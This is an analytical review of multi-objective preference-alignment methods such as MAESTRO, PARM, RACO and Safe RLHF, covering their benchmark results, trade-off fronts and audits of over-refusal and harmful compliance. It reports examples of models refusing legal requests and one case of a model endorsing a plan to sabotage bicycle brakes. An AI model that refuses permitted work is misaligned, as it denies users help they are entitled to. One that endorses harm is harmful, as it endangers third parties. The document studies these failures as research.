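*Multi-objective decoding* (MOD) also starts with one expert per objective, but combines their outputs instead of their parameters. Each expert gives every possible next token a probability, and MOD multiplies these together after raising each to the power of its objective's weight:

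$$\pi_w(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\propto\prod_i\pi_i(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})^{w_i}.$$

Suppose a response can begin only with "Sure" or "Sorry". The helpful expert gives "Sure" a probability of 0.90 and the harmless expert gives it 0.02. With equal weights, MOD gives "Sure" a probability of 0.30, less than the ordinary average of 0.46, because a very low probability from one expert lowers MOD's result more than it lowers the average.

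The rule comes from the formula for the best policy under a weighted reward. If every expert is the exact RLHF solution for its own reward, with the same reference model and $\beta$, then

$$\prod_i\pi_i(y\mid x)^{w_i}\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i r_i(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

which is the policy that multi-objective RLHF tries to reach. This is exact for whole responses but only approximate when applied one token at a time, because the right probability for a token depends on everything that could follow it. MOD also needs experts with the same vocabulary, and it has to run all of them for every token.

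PARM, the method that Lin and colleagues proposed, leaves the main model frozen and trains one smaller *autoregressive reward model*, which scores each possible next token. The next-token probabilities are then

$$\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\propto\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;\pi_{\theta(w)}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})^{1/\beta},$$

where $\pi_{\theta(w)}$ is the reward model, itself a language model whose parameters depend on the weights. Each training step draws random weights and minimises a weighted sum of preference losses. The earlier method GenARM trains a separate reward model for each objective and combines them only during generation.

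On harmlessness and helpfulness, with the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca as the main model, the scores were:

| Method | Hypervolume | Inner product |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 69.79 | 1.40 |
| MOD | 89.96 | 2.15 |
| GenARM | 99.34 | 0.80 |
| PARM | 113.38 | 2.59 |

A 7-billion-parameter PARM also steered a frozen 65-billion-parameter Alpaca and again scored higher than GenARM. The main advantage of this approach is that the developer never has to train the large model.

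Lin and colleagues state that PARM makes generation faster by a factor equal to the number of objectives, but their timings show a smaller gain. With three objectives, generating 512 tokens took 39.0 seconds with PARM and 48.4 with GenARM, so PARM was 1.24 times as fast. The main model has to run in either case, and in that test it was much larger than the reward models.

### Giving the weights to a single model

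Rewards-in-Context writes target reward scores into the prompt, so it needs a rule for turning a user's weights into targets. According to *ParetoHqD* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), any objective with more than an equal share of the weight gets its highest score in the training data as its target, and only the targets for less important objectives vary. With two objectives, harmlessness weights of 0.6 and 0.9 give the same harmlessness target. The two requests still have different helpfulness targets, but the model may have seen few examples that combine the requested scores. The method also assumes that the developer knows the range of each reward.

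Panacea builds the objectives' weights into the network by adding a small LoRA update to each layer, part of which grows in proportion to each weight. As in Rewarded Soups, the parameters move along a straight line as the weights change, but Panacea trains the models along the line, while Rewarded Soups trains only the models at the ends. PARM's reward model works similarly but lets the weights control many more directions in each layer. When Lin and colleagues replaced this design with Panacea's, PARM's hypervolume fell from 113.38 to 101.81.

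*Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) introduces MO-ODPO, which writes the weights into the prompt as plain numbers and trains with DPO on pairs of responses labelled by their weighted reward. The method assumes that the rewards share a scale and that changing the weights can change which response in a pair is preferred.

The table compares these methods with MAESTRO, described in the next part. The GPU hours are Lee and colleagues' figures for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails.

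| Method | Models trained | Models run per response | Main requirement | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-objective RLHF | One per set of weights | One | None | 101.94 |
| Rewarded Soups | One per objective | One, after merging | Same starting model | 18.53 |
| Bone Soups | One per objective | One, after merging | Same starting model, suitable $\beta$ | At least 18.78 |
| MOD | One per objective | One per objective | Same vocabulary | – |
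| PARM | One reward model | Main model and reward model | Same vocabulary | – |
| Rewards-in-Context | One | One | Known reward ranges | 20.12 |
| Panacea | One | One | Special LoRA layers | 20.37 |
| MO-ODPO | One | One | Rewards on one scale | – |
| MAESTRO | One | One | None | 8.95 |

Merging seems as efficient to run as a single steerable model only if many requests use the same weights. Gupta and colleagues point out that if every user of a service chose different weights, the service would have to merge parameters for every query.

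### How MAESTRO trains on the hardest weights

A steerable model has to practise on many sets of weights, and most methods draw them from a distribution that stays fixed during training. Lee and colleagues argue that this can leave some users badly served. They prove a lemma that compares two policies. In the following example, 90% of the weights drawn in training are of one kind and 10% are of another:

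| | Score on common weights | Score on rare weights | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 1.20 |
| Policy 2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.96 |

Policy 1 scores 0.3 higher than Policy 2 on the common weights and 0.3 lower on the rare ones. Training for the average selects Policy 1, although its worst-served users get half the score they would get from Policy 2. In general, if the rare weights have probability $\varepsilon$ and both differences have size $\Delta$, Policy 1's average is higher by $(1-2\varepsilon)\Delta$, so training selects it whenever $\varepsilon$ is below one half.

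The lemma assumes that only these two policies are available. A steerable model could in principle behave like Policy 1 for the common weights and like Policy 2 for the rare ones, which would outperform both. With enough capacity and training, a model would not need to serve some users worse in order to serve others better, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that such a model would be optimal under any fixed distribution. The lemma therefore describes a risk for models that are too small or too briefly trained.

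MAESTRO deals with this risk by changing the distribution as it trains. The aim is

$$\max_\theta\min_\alpha\;\mathbb{E}_{w\sim\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)}\left[w\cdot J(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid w))\right],$$

where $J$ is the list of average rewards and $\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)$ is a *Dirichlet distribution*, a standard way to draw random weights that sum to 1. It has one parameter per objective. If all of them are 1, every set of weights is equally likely. Larger values concentrate the draws near equal weights, and smaller values concentrate them near the extremes.

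Each round of training has four steps:

1. Draw weights for 8 prompts from the current distribution. Write them at the start of each prompt as an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", followed by a short description of each objective, and generate responses.
2. Score the responses on each objective relative to the rest of the batch, on a scale from 0 to 1, and combine the scores using the weights.
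3. Adjust $\alpha$ so that weights with low combined scores become more likely.
4. Draw weights for 64 new prompts from the adjusted distribution, generate responses, and update the policy by reinforcement learning on the weighted reward.

The relative scores in step 2 keep an objective with large rewards from dominating $\alpha$. But step 4 uses the raw rewards, so the effective weights can still differ from the ones in the prompt.

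A more basic problem is that a set of weights can score low without being under-trained. In the earlier example, where a full answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness and a refusal scores the reverse, the best possible weighted score is 1 when all the weight is on one objective but only 0.5 with equal weights. Even a perfect model would therefore score lowest with equal weights. Lee and colleagues found much lower scores near the middle of the range of weights than at the extremes, and take this to mean that the method concentrates on real conflicts. It would be better to focus on the weights whose scores fall furthest below the best achievable, but finding those best scores would require the separate training runs that MAESTRO is meant to avoid.

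### What MAESTRO achieved

Lee and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with five seeds and tested each method at 11 sets of weights. These are the average results:

| Objectives | Method | Hypervolume | Inner product | Minimum return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness and helpfulness (BeaverTails) | MAESTRO | 10.59 | 1.320 | 0.760 |
| | Bone Soups | 9.48 | 1.124 | 0.407 |
| | Rewarded Soups | 8.79 | 0.976 | 0.293 |
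| | Panacea | 7.72 | 0.766 | 0.315 |
| | Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 | 0.828 | 0.024 |
| Summary quality and faithfulness (Reddit) | MAESTRO | 1.478 | 0.604 | −0.282 |
| | Bone Soups | 1.470 | 0.645 | −0.184 |
| | Rewards-in-Context | 1.321 | 0.331 | −0.244 |
| | Rewarded Soups | 0.923 | 0.329 | −0.274 |
| | Panacea | 0.790 | 0.670 | −0.618 |

On BeaverTails, MAESTRO is clearly ahead on all three measures. It also leads on humour and helpfulness, with a hypervolume of 8.87 against 6.98 for Bone Soups. On summaries, its lead in hypervolume is well within the noise, and it comes third on inner product. It also serves its worst-off users less well than Bone Soups does on this task, by several times the variation between seeds. This is disappointing for a method designed around the worst case, though these objectives conflict so little that there was not much to improve.

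The comparison may be somewhat unfair to Bone Soups because Lee and colleagues did not test the full method. They reasonably left out its last step, which pushes the merged model further from the starting model, because the released code tuned that step on data that overlapped with the training set.

MAESTRO uses 8.95 GPU hours, about the same as a single run of multi-objective RLHF. Rewarded Soups uses more because it needs two such runs, and it would need three with three objectives.

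More surprisingly, in the plotted fronts, MAESTRO matches or beats separate models trained for each set of weights. A dedicated model should do at least as well as a shared one if both are fully trained, so the dedicated models were probably still improving after their single pass through the data. The penalty for moving away from the reference model may also affect a shared model differently. MAESTRO's results are good evidence that sharing works well with limited training, but they don't show that it would still match dedicated models with more training.

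The trained model can also follow weights for a pair of objectives it was not trained on. Lee and colleagues took a model trained on harmlessness and helpfulness and prompted it to trade off humour and helpfulness, then did the reverse. Changing only the prompt was enough to cover most of a front, with four to five times the range of the starting model given the same prompts.

### Which weights should training sample?

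Lee and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues both found that a fixed distribution of weights can ruin a steerable model, and that the best distribution depends on the objectives. The distributions that Lee and colleagues tried differ greatly in how often they give one objective nearly all the weight. With two objectives, one gets more than 90% of the weight in 41% of draws when both Dirichlet parameters are 0.5, in 20% when they are 1, and in 0.2% when they are 5.

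The setting of 5 was the best of the three for harmlessness and helpfulness on HH-RLHF, but the worst for humour and helpfulness, where it collapsed the front. Gupta and colleagues saw a similar reversal with MO-ODPO. Sampling too many extreme weights on harmlessness and helpfulness produced a model that was either helpful or harmless but could not balance the two. Sampling too many balanced weights on summaries made all the responses cluster around one point.

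These results fit a pattern, though it rests on only three pairs of objectives. Harmlessness and helpfulness conflict most, and for that pair the model needs to train on nearly equal weights. When objectives conflict less, nearly equal weights all reward nearly the same responses, so the model may need extreme weights to learn that the weights in the prompt matter. If the pattern holds more widely, a developer could measure the correlation between the rewards before training and use it to choose the distribution of training weights.

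MAESTRO matched or beat all three fixed weight distributions on both pairs of objectives. Its advantage was modest for harmlessness and helpfulness and much larger for humour and helpfulness. The larger advantage is harder to explain if the method mostly moves towards balanced weights, since those collapsed the front. A distribution that starts uniform and then shifts may give the model enough training on both balanced and unbalanced weights.

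### A front that would not spread

Gupta and colleagues tested MO-ODPO on two sizes of Google's PaLM 2 model. On both HH-RLHF and Reddit summaries, its front dominated those of Rewarded Soups, Rewards-in-Context and a model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning with the weights in the prompt. The points on its front were also evenly spaced. The only method it did not dominate was a version of Rewarded Soups with DPO-trained experts, because those experts scored higher on their own objectives. When Gemini 1.0 Ultra judged the responses, MO-ODPO's win rate was 3 to 15% higher than those of the other methods.

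Lee and colleagues could not reproduce the spread on Llama-2-7B. They tried three learning rates, three sampling distributions and two values of $\beta$, and put the rewards on a common scale as the method requires, but the fronts on BeaverTails stayed collapsed. Training for four epochs improved the scores slightly but did not spread out the fronts.

Their explanation is that MO-ODPO learns only which of two responses won. If the starting model's responses don't already differ on both objectives, changing the weights never changes the winner, so the model doesn't learn to respond to the weights. They note that Gupta and colleagues trained a larger model for longer and adjusted all its parameters instead of using LoRA, and they attribute the collapse to their own setting rather than to the method.

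This explanation is plausible but incomplete. By Lee and colleagues' own count, the harmlessness and helpfulness reward models disagree about roughly three in four pairs of the starting model's responses, and the weights can decide the winner of each such pair. That count may include responses to different prompts, whereas MO-ODPO compares only responses to the same prompt. Model size may not be the main factor either, since Gupta and colleagues also got a strong front with the smaller PaLM 2 model. Repeating the Llama experiment with full fine-tuning would be a useful next test.

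### Training many models cheaply

ParetoHqD instead trains a separate model for each set of weights, and makes this practical by reducing the training each model needs. It first scores a dataset of existing responses and keeps those on or near the Pareto front. It then represents each set of weights as a line through the space of reward scores, and trains a model to imitate the 100 responses closest to that line. In a second stage, three of these models generate new responses, and each model trains on the 50 that best suit its weights.

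Because ParetoHqD selects individual responses instead of maximising a weighted sum, it can choose compromises that no weights would select. Gu and colleagues confirmed this on a dataset they built so that its Pareto front bends inward. ParetoHqD selected examples from the bend, while selection by weighted sum picked none.

The comparison of methods used Llama-2-7B and the HH-RLHF dataset. A response counted as collapsed if it had fewer than five words or repeated a short phrase more than three times.

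| Method | Hypervolume | Collapsed responses | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParetoHqD | 0.753 | 7.0% | 56 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.633 | 41.9% | 132 |
| MODPO | 0.507 | 14.0% | 514 |
| Multi-objective RLHF | 0.378 | 35.4% | 2,273 |
| Rewarded Soups | 0.361 | 31.3% | 924 |
| MOD | 0.355 | 49.7% | 924 |

Most of ParetoHqD's compute goes into generating responses for the second stage. Each additional set of weights takes only about 0.56 GPU hours of training in the first stage, and the second stage uses half as many examples. The developer still has to store a separate model for each set of weights, which an earlier version of the paper lists as a limitation. The hypervolume comparison also gives an advantage to methods tested at 11 sets of weights over MODPO and multi-objective RLHF, which Gu and colleagues tested at only five.

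Weighted sums don't seem to be the main cause of the collapsed responses, although Gu and colleagues blame them for teaching a model conflicting patterns. In their own control experiment, they chose the 100 training examples by weighted sum, and only 6.7% of responses collapsed, compared with 6.1% for the first stage of ParetoHqD and 35.7% for imitating the full dataset. The small, carefully chosen set of examples therefore accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Multi-objective RLHF started from a model that had imitated the training set, so it may have inherited the problem.

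Rankings of these methods also vary between papers. Gu and colleagues found that Rewards-in-Context did much better than Rewarded Soups on harmlessness and helpfulness. Xie and colleagues found that it did much worse, with a hypervolume of 0.45 against 1.06 for Rewarded Soups, though both teams used Llama-2-7B and HH-RLHF. On summaries, Xie and colleagues found that Rewards-in-Context had the highest hypervolume of four methods, but only 6 of its 11 points were on its own Pareto front. GPU hours vary even more. One run of multi-objective RLHF took about 455 GPU hours in Gu and colleagues' experiments and 9.3 in Lee and colleagues', so GPU hours are only comparable within a single paper.

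## Do the results hold across model families?

Two papers can rank alignment methods differently even when both train Llama-2-7B, so the ranking could easily change with the model too. Chen and colleagues tested RACO, their method for handling gradient conflict, on Alibaba's Qwen3, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Google's Gemma 3. They compared it with AMoPO and the weighted DPO loss, giving one objective a weight of 0.2, 0.35, 0.5, 0.65 or 0.8 and the other objective the rest.

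| Objectives | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality and conciseness | Instruct | Instruct | – |
| Quality and faithfulness | Instruct | Instruct | – |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | Base and instruct | – | Base and instruct |

An *instruct* model has already been trained to follow requests and refuse dangerous ones, while a *base* model has only learned to predict text. The base models could not answer questions well enough, so Chen and colleagues first trained them to imitate answers from BeaverTails.

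The comparison across families covers two families per task, and only Qwen appears in both tasks. No model has more than 8 billion parameters. The Llama model is twice the size of the Qwen model, so a difference between their summaries could come from size as easily as from family.

### Fronts for summaries

For quality and conciseness, RACO has the outermost front on both Qwen and Llama. Its advantage is mainly in the objective with less weight. When the weights on Qwen were unequal, AMoPO and the weighted loss generally improved the favoured objective at the other's expense, while RACO improved both. On Llama, with a weight of 0.8 on quality, all three methods improved quality but only RACO also improved conciseness. These scores are margins on existing pairs of summaries, so the results hold across the two families for how RACO changes a model's rankings, which may differ from how it changes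 the model's writing.

The faithfulness test did use new summaries. RACO again had the better Pareto front in both families, and its lead was clearest when one objective had 0.8 of the weight. On Llama, the two ends of its front beat the other methods on both objectives.

The fronts differ a lot in size, though. Llama's graph covers about 0.15 points of quality and 0.12 of faithfulness. Qwen's covers about 0.10 and 0.03, even with all three methods and the model before training included. If the faithfulness scores of individual summaries have a standard deviation of 0.5, an average over 2,000 posts has a standard error of 0.011, which is more than a third of Qwen's faithfulness range. Using the same posts for every method makes the comparison less noisy than this suggests, but it would take repeated training runs to show that RACO's lead on Qwen is real.

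### Fronts and win rates for safety

Chen and colleagues report that RACO achieved a better trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness on all four Qwen and Gemma models. On base Qwen and instruct Gemma, they found that only RACO consistently avoided improving one objective at the other's expense. However, they report that at high harmlessness weights, RACO's models scored slightly lower on harmlessness than the competing models, though much higher on helpfulness. A user who cares only about harmlessness would therefore do better with one of the other methods.

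They also instructed GPT-5.1 to compare RACO's answers with each baseline's, putting harmlessness first. The table shows how often RACO won at each weight on helpfulness.

| Starting model | Baseline | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Weighted DPO | 63.9% | 50.6% | 53.0% |
| | AMoPO | 78.9% | 59.0% | 66.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Weighted DPO | 57.8% | 64.5% | 53.6% |
| | AMoPO | 43.4% | 49.4% | 54.2% |
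| Gemma-3-4B-Instruct | Weighted DPO | 47.6% | 48.8% | 54.8% |
| | AMoPO | 45.8% | 47.0% | 63.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B-Base | Weighted DPO | 57.8% | 59.0% | 70.5% |
| | AMoPO | 66.3% | 71.1% | 76.5% |

RACO's win rate falls below 50% in six of the 24 comparisons, all of them on base Qwen or instruct Gemma. The win rates are all multiples of 1/166, which suggests that the test used 83 prompts and either counted ties as half a win or judged each pair in both orders. With 83 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. By that standard, none of the six results below 50% is a clear loss, and RACO has nine clear wins, six over AMoPO and three over weighted DPO. The evidence that RACO beats weighted DPO, the simpler baseline, is therefore fairly thin.

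Instruction tuning has no consistent effect either. RACO's average win rate is higher for the instruct model on Qwen (62%, against 54% for the base model) but higher for the base model on Gemma (67%, against 51% for the instruct model).

Chen and colleagues expected RACO's weaker results at high harmlessness weights, because a judge that puts harmlessness first will penalise a model that gives up a little harmlessness for a lot of helpfulness. If so, RACO's win rate should rise with the weight on helpfulness. It does on both Gemma models, but on instruct Qwen RACO does best at a helpfulness weight of 0.2. The explanation also doesn't fully excuse the weaker results, since a user who puts 80% of the weight on harmlessness wants something close to what the judge was told to reward.

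At the other end, where helpfulness gets 80% of the weight, the judge may overstate RACO's advantage, because the safer answer usually wins even though the user cares more about helpfulness. In one of the paper's examples at this setting, a user plans to break a man's bicycle brakes "so he can disappear". Base Gemma trained with AMoPO called this a great plan, while the version trained with RACO told the user not to do it and suggested talking to the man. RACO's answer is better at almost any weights.

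In the other example, a user asks the instruction-tuned Gemma for slang terms for adult films. The version trained with AMoPO gives a list, while the version trained with RACO refuses and offers to discuss genre labels and film criticism instead. Chen and colleagues count this as a success for RACO. But the request is legal, and a user who had asked for 80% helpfulness could reasonably be annoyed by the refusal.

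### A different setting for each model

RACO also differed slightly between models. Chen and colleagues tuned its correction radius $c$ for each model, which sets the largest possible angle between a training step and the user's weighted gradient at $\arcsin c$.

| Models | Radius $c$ | Largest angle |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen and Llama instruct | 0.4 | 24° |
| Gemma instruct | 0.7 | 44° |
| Qwen and Gemma base | 0.8 | 53° |

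The radius limits how far RACO can turn from the requested direction, and the values chosen for the base models let it turn more than twice as far as on instruct Qwen. Such tuning is normal, but the results show only that RACO can work on these models after a search for the right radius. A developer with a new model would have to repeat the search. Radii close to 0.4 gave similar results on Qwen, but this is little evidence of how sensitive Gemma is to the radius, because the value chosen there was much higher.

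Independent replications would help. In *RACO reproduction bundle*, ai-sherpa implemented the method from the paper because there was no official code, and set up a comparison on Qwen3-1.7B with BeaverTails, 1,500 training examples and a radius of 0.5. The comparison can test whether the method works when someone else implements it, though on a smaller model from a family the paper already covers.

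### Why fronts from different families don't line up

It is tempting to draw the fronts for Qwen and Gemma on one graph and see which is further out. The two families start in such different places that this would mostly compare their earlier training. These are the approximate ranges of the paper's graphs, which include each model before preference training:

| Starting model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
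|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | −2 to 1 | −0.5 to 3 |
| Gemma-3-4B-Base | −1.5 to 0 | −1 to 2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 1.5 to 3 | 4.2 to 5.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B-Instruct | 2.5 to 3.5 | 2 to 4 |

Every version of instruct Qwen scores higher on harmlessness than every version of instruct Gemma. This gap exists before preference training, so it isn't evidence of how well RACO handles conflict in either family.

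Earlier safety training also affects how much the weights can change a model's behavior. Base Qwen's harmlessness scores span about 3.5 points, while instruct Qwen's span only 1. Instruct Qwen's responses also changed little in two examples. Asked for a sexually explicit scene, the model refused at harmlessness weights of both 0.8 and 0.5, but at 0.5 it offered to write a romantic scene instead. Asked what to do after accidentally kicking a classmate, it gave nearly the same advice at both weights, in a slightly different tone.

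Response length also complicates the comparison between model families. On the summary graphs, every version of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen gets a higher quality score than every version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama. Qwen may write better summaries, but if the GPT-2 judge gives longer summaries higher scores, Qwen could also score higher by writing more.

Margins also depend on the scale of a model's log-probabilities. Suppose two models both prefer the better summary in 80% of pairs. If the log-probabilities of the two summaries always differ by 1 in the first model and by 3 in the second, their margins are 0.64 and 0.77. The second model looks better, although both rank the summaries equally well.

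Win rates can't be compared across families either, because each one compares two versions of the same starting model. RACO's win rate against AMoPO was 79% on instruct Qwen and 46% on instruct Gemma, but this doesn't mean that the resulting Qwen model is safer than the Gemma one. Each was compared with a different AMoPO model, and GPT-5.1 may rate one family's style of refusal higher than the other's.

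### What should a fair comparison hold fixed?

A fairer test would start from base models of the same size and give them the same initial fine-tuning. Each method would get the same preference pairs, the same number of training steps and the same number of attempts at tuning its settings. The researchers would then compare answers of similar length, judged by people or by models from several families. Earlier safety training is the hardest factor to control because companies rarely publish all of it. Starting from base models removes most of it, though their training text may include some chatbot refusals.

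Even then, the useful comparison would be between methods within each family, so absolute scores wouldn't need to match across families. Researchers would check whether RACO's lead over the weighted loss holds in every family and is larger than the variation between training runs. Two families are too few to be convincing, because a method no better than its rival would come out ahead in both a quarter of the time. With five families, it would come out ahead in all of them about 3% of the time.

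### Larger models

Most multi-objective results from 2026 still come from small models. Lee and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B, and *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) used Alpaca-7B to trade off helpfulness and harmlessness.

The results on larger models come from methods that, like PARM, steer a frozen model. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (2026) treats the objectives as parties that each try to influence the same model, and calculates an equilibrium between them. When 7-billion-parameter reward models guided the 65-billion-parameter Alpaca, this method's front enclosed a larger area than those of MOD, GenARM and PARM. *UniARM* (2026) also steers Alpaca-65B, and reports 18.5% more hypervolume than PARM on the safety task.

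These results are encouraging for steering, but they don't show that RACO or any other training method would work at that size, because steering doesn't change the large model's parameters. They also add little variety, since the Alpaca models are fine-tuned versions of Meta's original LLaMA from 2023, which is very old for this field.

### What 21 finished models show

A different kind of evidence comes from models that companies have already released. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models of up to 72 billion parameters. Their main results use OR-Bench, which has 80,359 harmless prompts that look risky and 655 toxic ones. *Over-refusal* is the share of harmless prompts a model refuses. Harmful compliance here counts only answers with harmful content. Here are eight of the models:

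| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.04% | 13.79% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.13% | 15.69% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 0.17% | 0.00% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.67% | 0.46% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.88% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across the 21 models, those that complied with fewer harmful prompts did not tend to refuse more harmless ones, as they would if safety always reduced usefulness by a fixed amount. The correlation between the two rates was −0.03. Qwen-2.5-32B was no worse on either rate, and better on at least one, than 18 of the other 20 models, so most of them fell short of the best available trade-off.

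The two 32-billion-parameter models share an architecture and most of their training, because DeepSeek made its model by further training the base version of Qwen-2.5-32B. Both refuse few harmless prompts, at almost the same rate, but they differ by nearly 16 percentage points in how often they comply with harmful ones. Later training can evidently make a model much less safe without making it any more willing to answer harmless questions.

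However, the correlation depends heavily on Airavata, an Indian model that does badly on both measures. Without Airavata, the correlation is −0.40. Ranking the models instead of using their raw rates, which limits the effect of outliers, gives −0.31 with Airavata included. On another benchmark, XSTest, where Airavata refuses only 1.6% of safe prompts, the correlation is also −0.31. With so few models, none of these figures is clearly different from zero. But they are at least as consistent with a modest trade-off as with no trade-off, so Al Hasan and Biswas overstate their finding when they call the two failures "effectively orthogonal".

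### A trade-off inside each model

Even a correlation of exactly zero would leave room for a strict trade-off within every model. Suppose a model gives each prompt a danger score and refuses when the score is above a threshold $t$. Scores for harmless prompts follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and scores for harmful prompts follow the same curve shifted up by $d$. Then

$$\text{over-refusal}=1-\Phi(t),\qquad\text{harmful compliance}=\Phi(t-d),$$

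where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. A larger $d$ means that the model is better at telling the two kinds of prompt apart.

| Model | $d$ | $t$ | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, cautious | 2 | 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Weak, permissive | 2 | 2 | 2.3% | 50.0% |
| Strong, cautious | 4 | 2 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Strong, permissive | 4 | 3 | 0.1% | 15.9% |

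Raising the threshold always trades one failure for the other, but the correlation across the four models is only −0.13 because they also differ in how well they recognise danger. The audit therefore shows that the rate of this trade-off varies between models. It can't show what happens when a developer changes the weights on one model, which a Pareto front is meant to measure.

The example also suggests that a model can be made safer either by changing the threshold, which moves it along its front, or by improving $d$, which moves the front itself. *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) tries to move the front by changing the training prompts. Its method, MORA, looks for prompts that involve only one objective and rewrites them to involve several. Training on all the objectives at once raised the average overall reward by 4.6%.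 That percentage depends on the reward's arbitrary zero point, but if the effect is real, a front depends on the training data as well as the model. Two families would then have to be trained on the same prompts before their fronts could be compared.

The audit also leaves out most of what people mean by usefulness. A model gets the same over-refusal score whether it answers a harmless question well or badly. Al Hasan and Biswas didn't measure summaries either, so their results can't show whether a safer model summarises worse.

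### Does a family have its own safety profile?

Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that refusal and compliance vary less within model families than between them. They therefore consider one model reasonably representative of its family.

Their data support this for Qwen, whose 7-billion-parameter models refused between 0.8% and 2.9% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts over three generations. They support it much less for Llama. On ToxiGen, a benchmark of hateful and neutral statements about social groups, over-refusal rose from 6.6% in Llama-2-7B to 17.1% in Llama-3-8B, then fell to 8.6% in Llama-3.1-8B. On OR-Bench, over-refusal fell from 11.1% in Llama-3-8B to 0.3% in Llama-3.3-70B, while harmful compliance rose from 0.3% to 4.4%. A statistical test for a difference between families was also inconclusive, with $p=0.07$ for over-refusal and $p=0.14$ for harmful compliance.

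Harmful compliance is also hard to measure consistently. Al Hasan and Biswas used two models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-32B, to judge every answer. The correlation between the two judges' results was 0.99 for over-refusal rates but only 0.36 for harmful compliance rates. Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance rate was 1.12% with the Qwen judge and 0.11% with the Llama judge.

The paper's human check doesn't settle which judge to trust. One researcher reviewed 50 XSTest answers on which the judges had disagreed, and reportedly agreed with the Llama judge on 47 and the Qwen judge on 41. But a person can agree with at most one of two judges who give different labels, so the two numbers can't add up to more than 50. The paper also reports that the judges agreed perfectly on XSTest, which would have left no disagreements to review.

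## Should safety be a weight or a minimum requirement?

A weighted sum of helpfulness and safety lets a large enough gain in helpfulness outweigh harm. Suppose a model has two possible replies to a risky chemistry question. The cautious reply scores 2 for helpfulness and 0 for harm, and the full reply scores 12 for helpfulness and 2 for harm. With weights of 0.2 on helpfulness and 0.8 on safety, one point of harm cancels 4 points of helpfulness, so the full reply wins by 0.8 to 0.4. With weights of 0.1 and 0.9, one point of harm cancels 9 points of helpfulness and the cautious reply wins, but a full reply that scored 22 for helpfulness and the same 2 for harm would beat it. If helpfulness scores have no ceiling, no safety weight below 1 can rule out a harmful reply.

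With a minimum requirement, the developer instead sets a limit, such as a harm score of 1, discards every reply that scores above it and picks the most helpful of the rest. This rule selects the cautious reply, however helpful the other one is.

### How Safe RLHF finds its weight

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) introduced the method that most later work on such limits builds on. They train a reward model $r$ for helpfulness and a *cost model* $c$ for harm. Crowdworkers rank responses and label each one safe or unsafe, and the cost model learns from both, so harmful responses get a positive cost and harmless ones a negative cost.

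Dai and colleagues first write the requirement as a cost of at most 0 for every response. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this for everything a model might write, so they relax it to a limit $\tau$ on the average cost:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]\quad\text{with}\quad\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)]\le\tau.$$

Training then alternates between two updates. The first changes the policy to increase

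$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda\,c(x,y)}{1+\lambda}\right],$$

minus the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model. The *multiplier* $\lambda$ is a non-negative number that sets how much cost matters. The second update raises $\lambda$ when the average cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below:

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\lambda_k\left(\mathbb{E}[c]-\tau\right),$$

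where $\alpha$ is a step size.

The first formula is a weighted sum. Helpfulness has a weight of $1/(1+\lambda)$ and safety has $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, so $\lambda=1$ means equal weights and $\lambda=4$ puts 0.8 on safety. The limit $\tau$ isn't in the formula, so it affects the policy only through $\lambda$. The value of $\lambda$ settles only when the average cost equals the limit, or when $\lambda$ has dropped to almost zero because the model meets the limit anyway. Once the developer chooses the limit, the prompts, the starting model and the two scorers determine the weight.

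Take the earlier pair of answers, in which the full answer is 1 point more helpful and 5 points less harmless than the cautious one. Let their costs be 3 and −2, with a limit of 0 on the average. Full answers can then make up at most 40% of replies. If the penalty for moving away from the reference model has a strength of 1, the exact solutions are:

| Full answers before training | Resulting weight on safety | Full answers after training |
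|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 23% |
| 50% | 0.23 | 40% |
| 90% | 0.60 | 40% |

The same limit leads to very different weights. In the first row, the model starts well inside the limit, so training puts no weight on safety and the share of harmful answers more than doubles.

Safe RLHF still lets greater helpfulness offset harm when comparing two replies. At $\lambda=4$, a reply that scores 1 point higher on harm is preferred if it scores more than 4 points higher on helpfulness. The method limits only average harm, so the objection to weighted sums still applies to individual replies.

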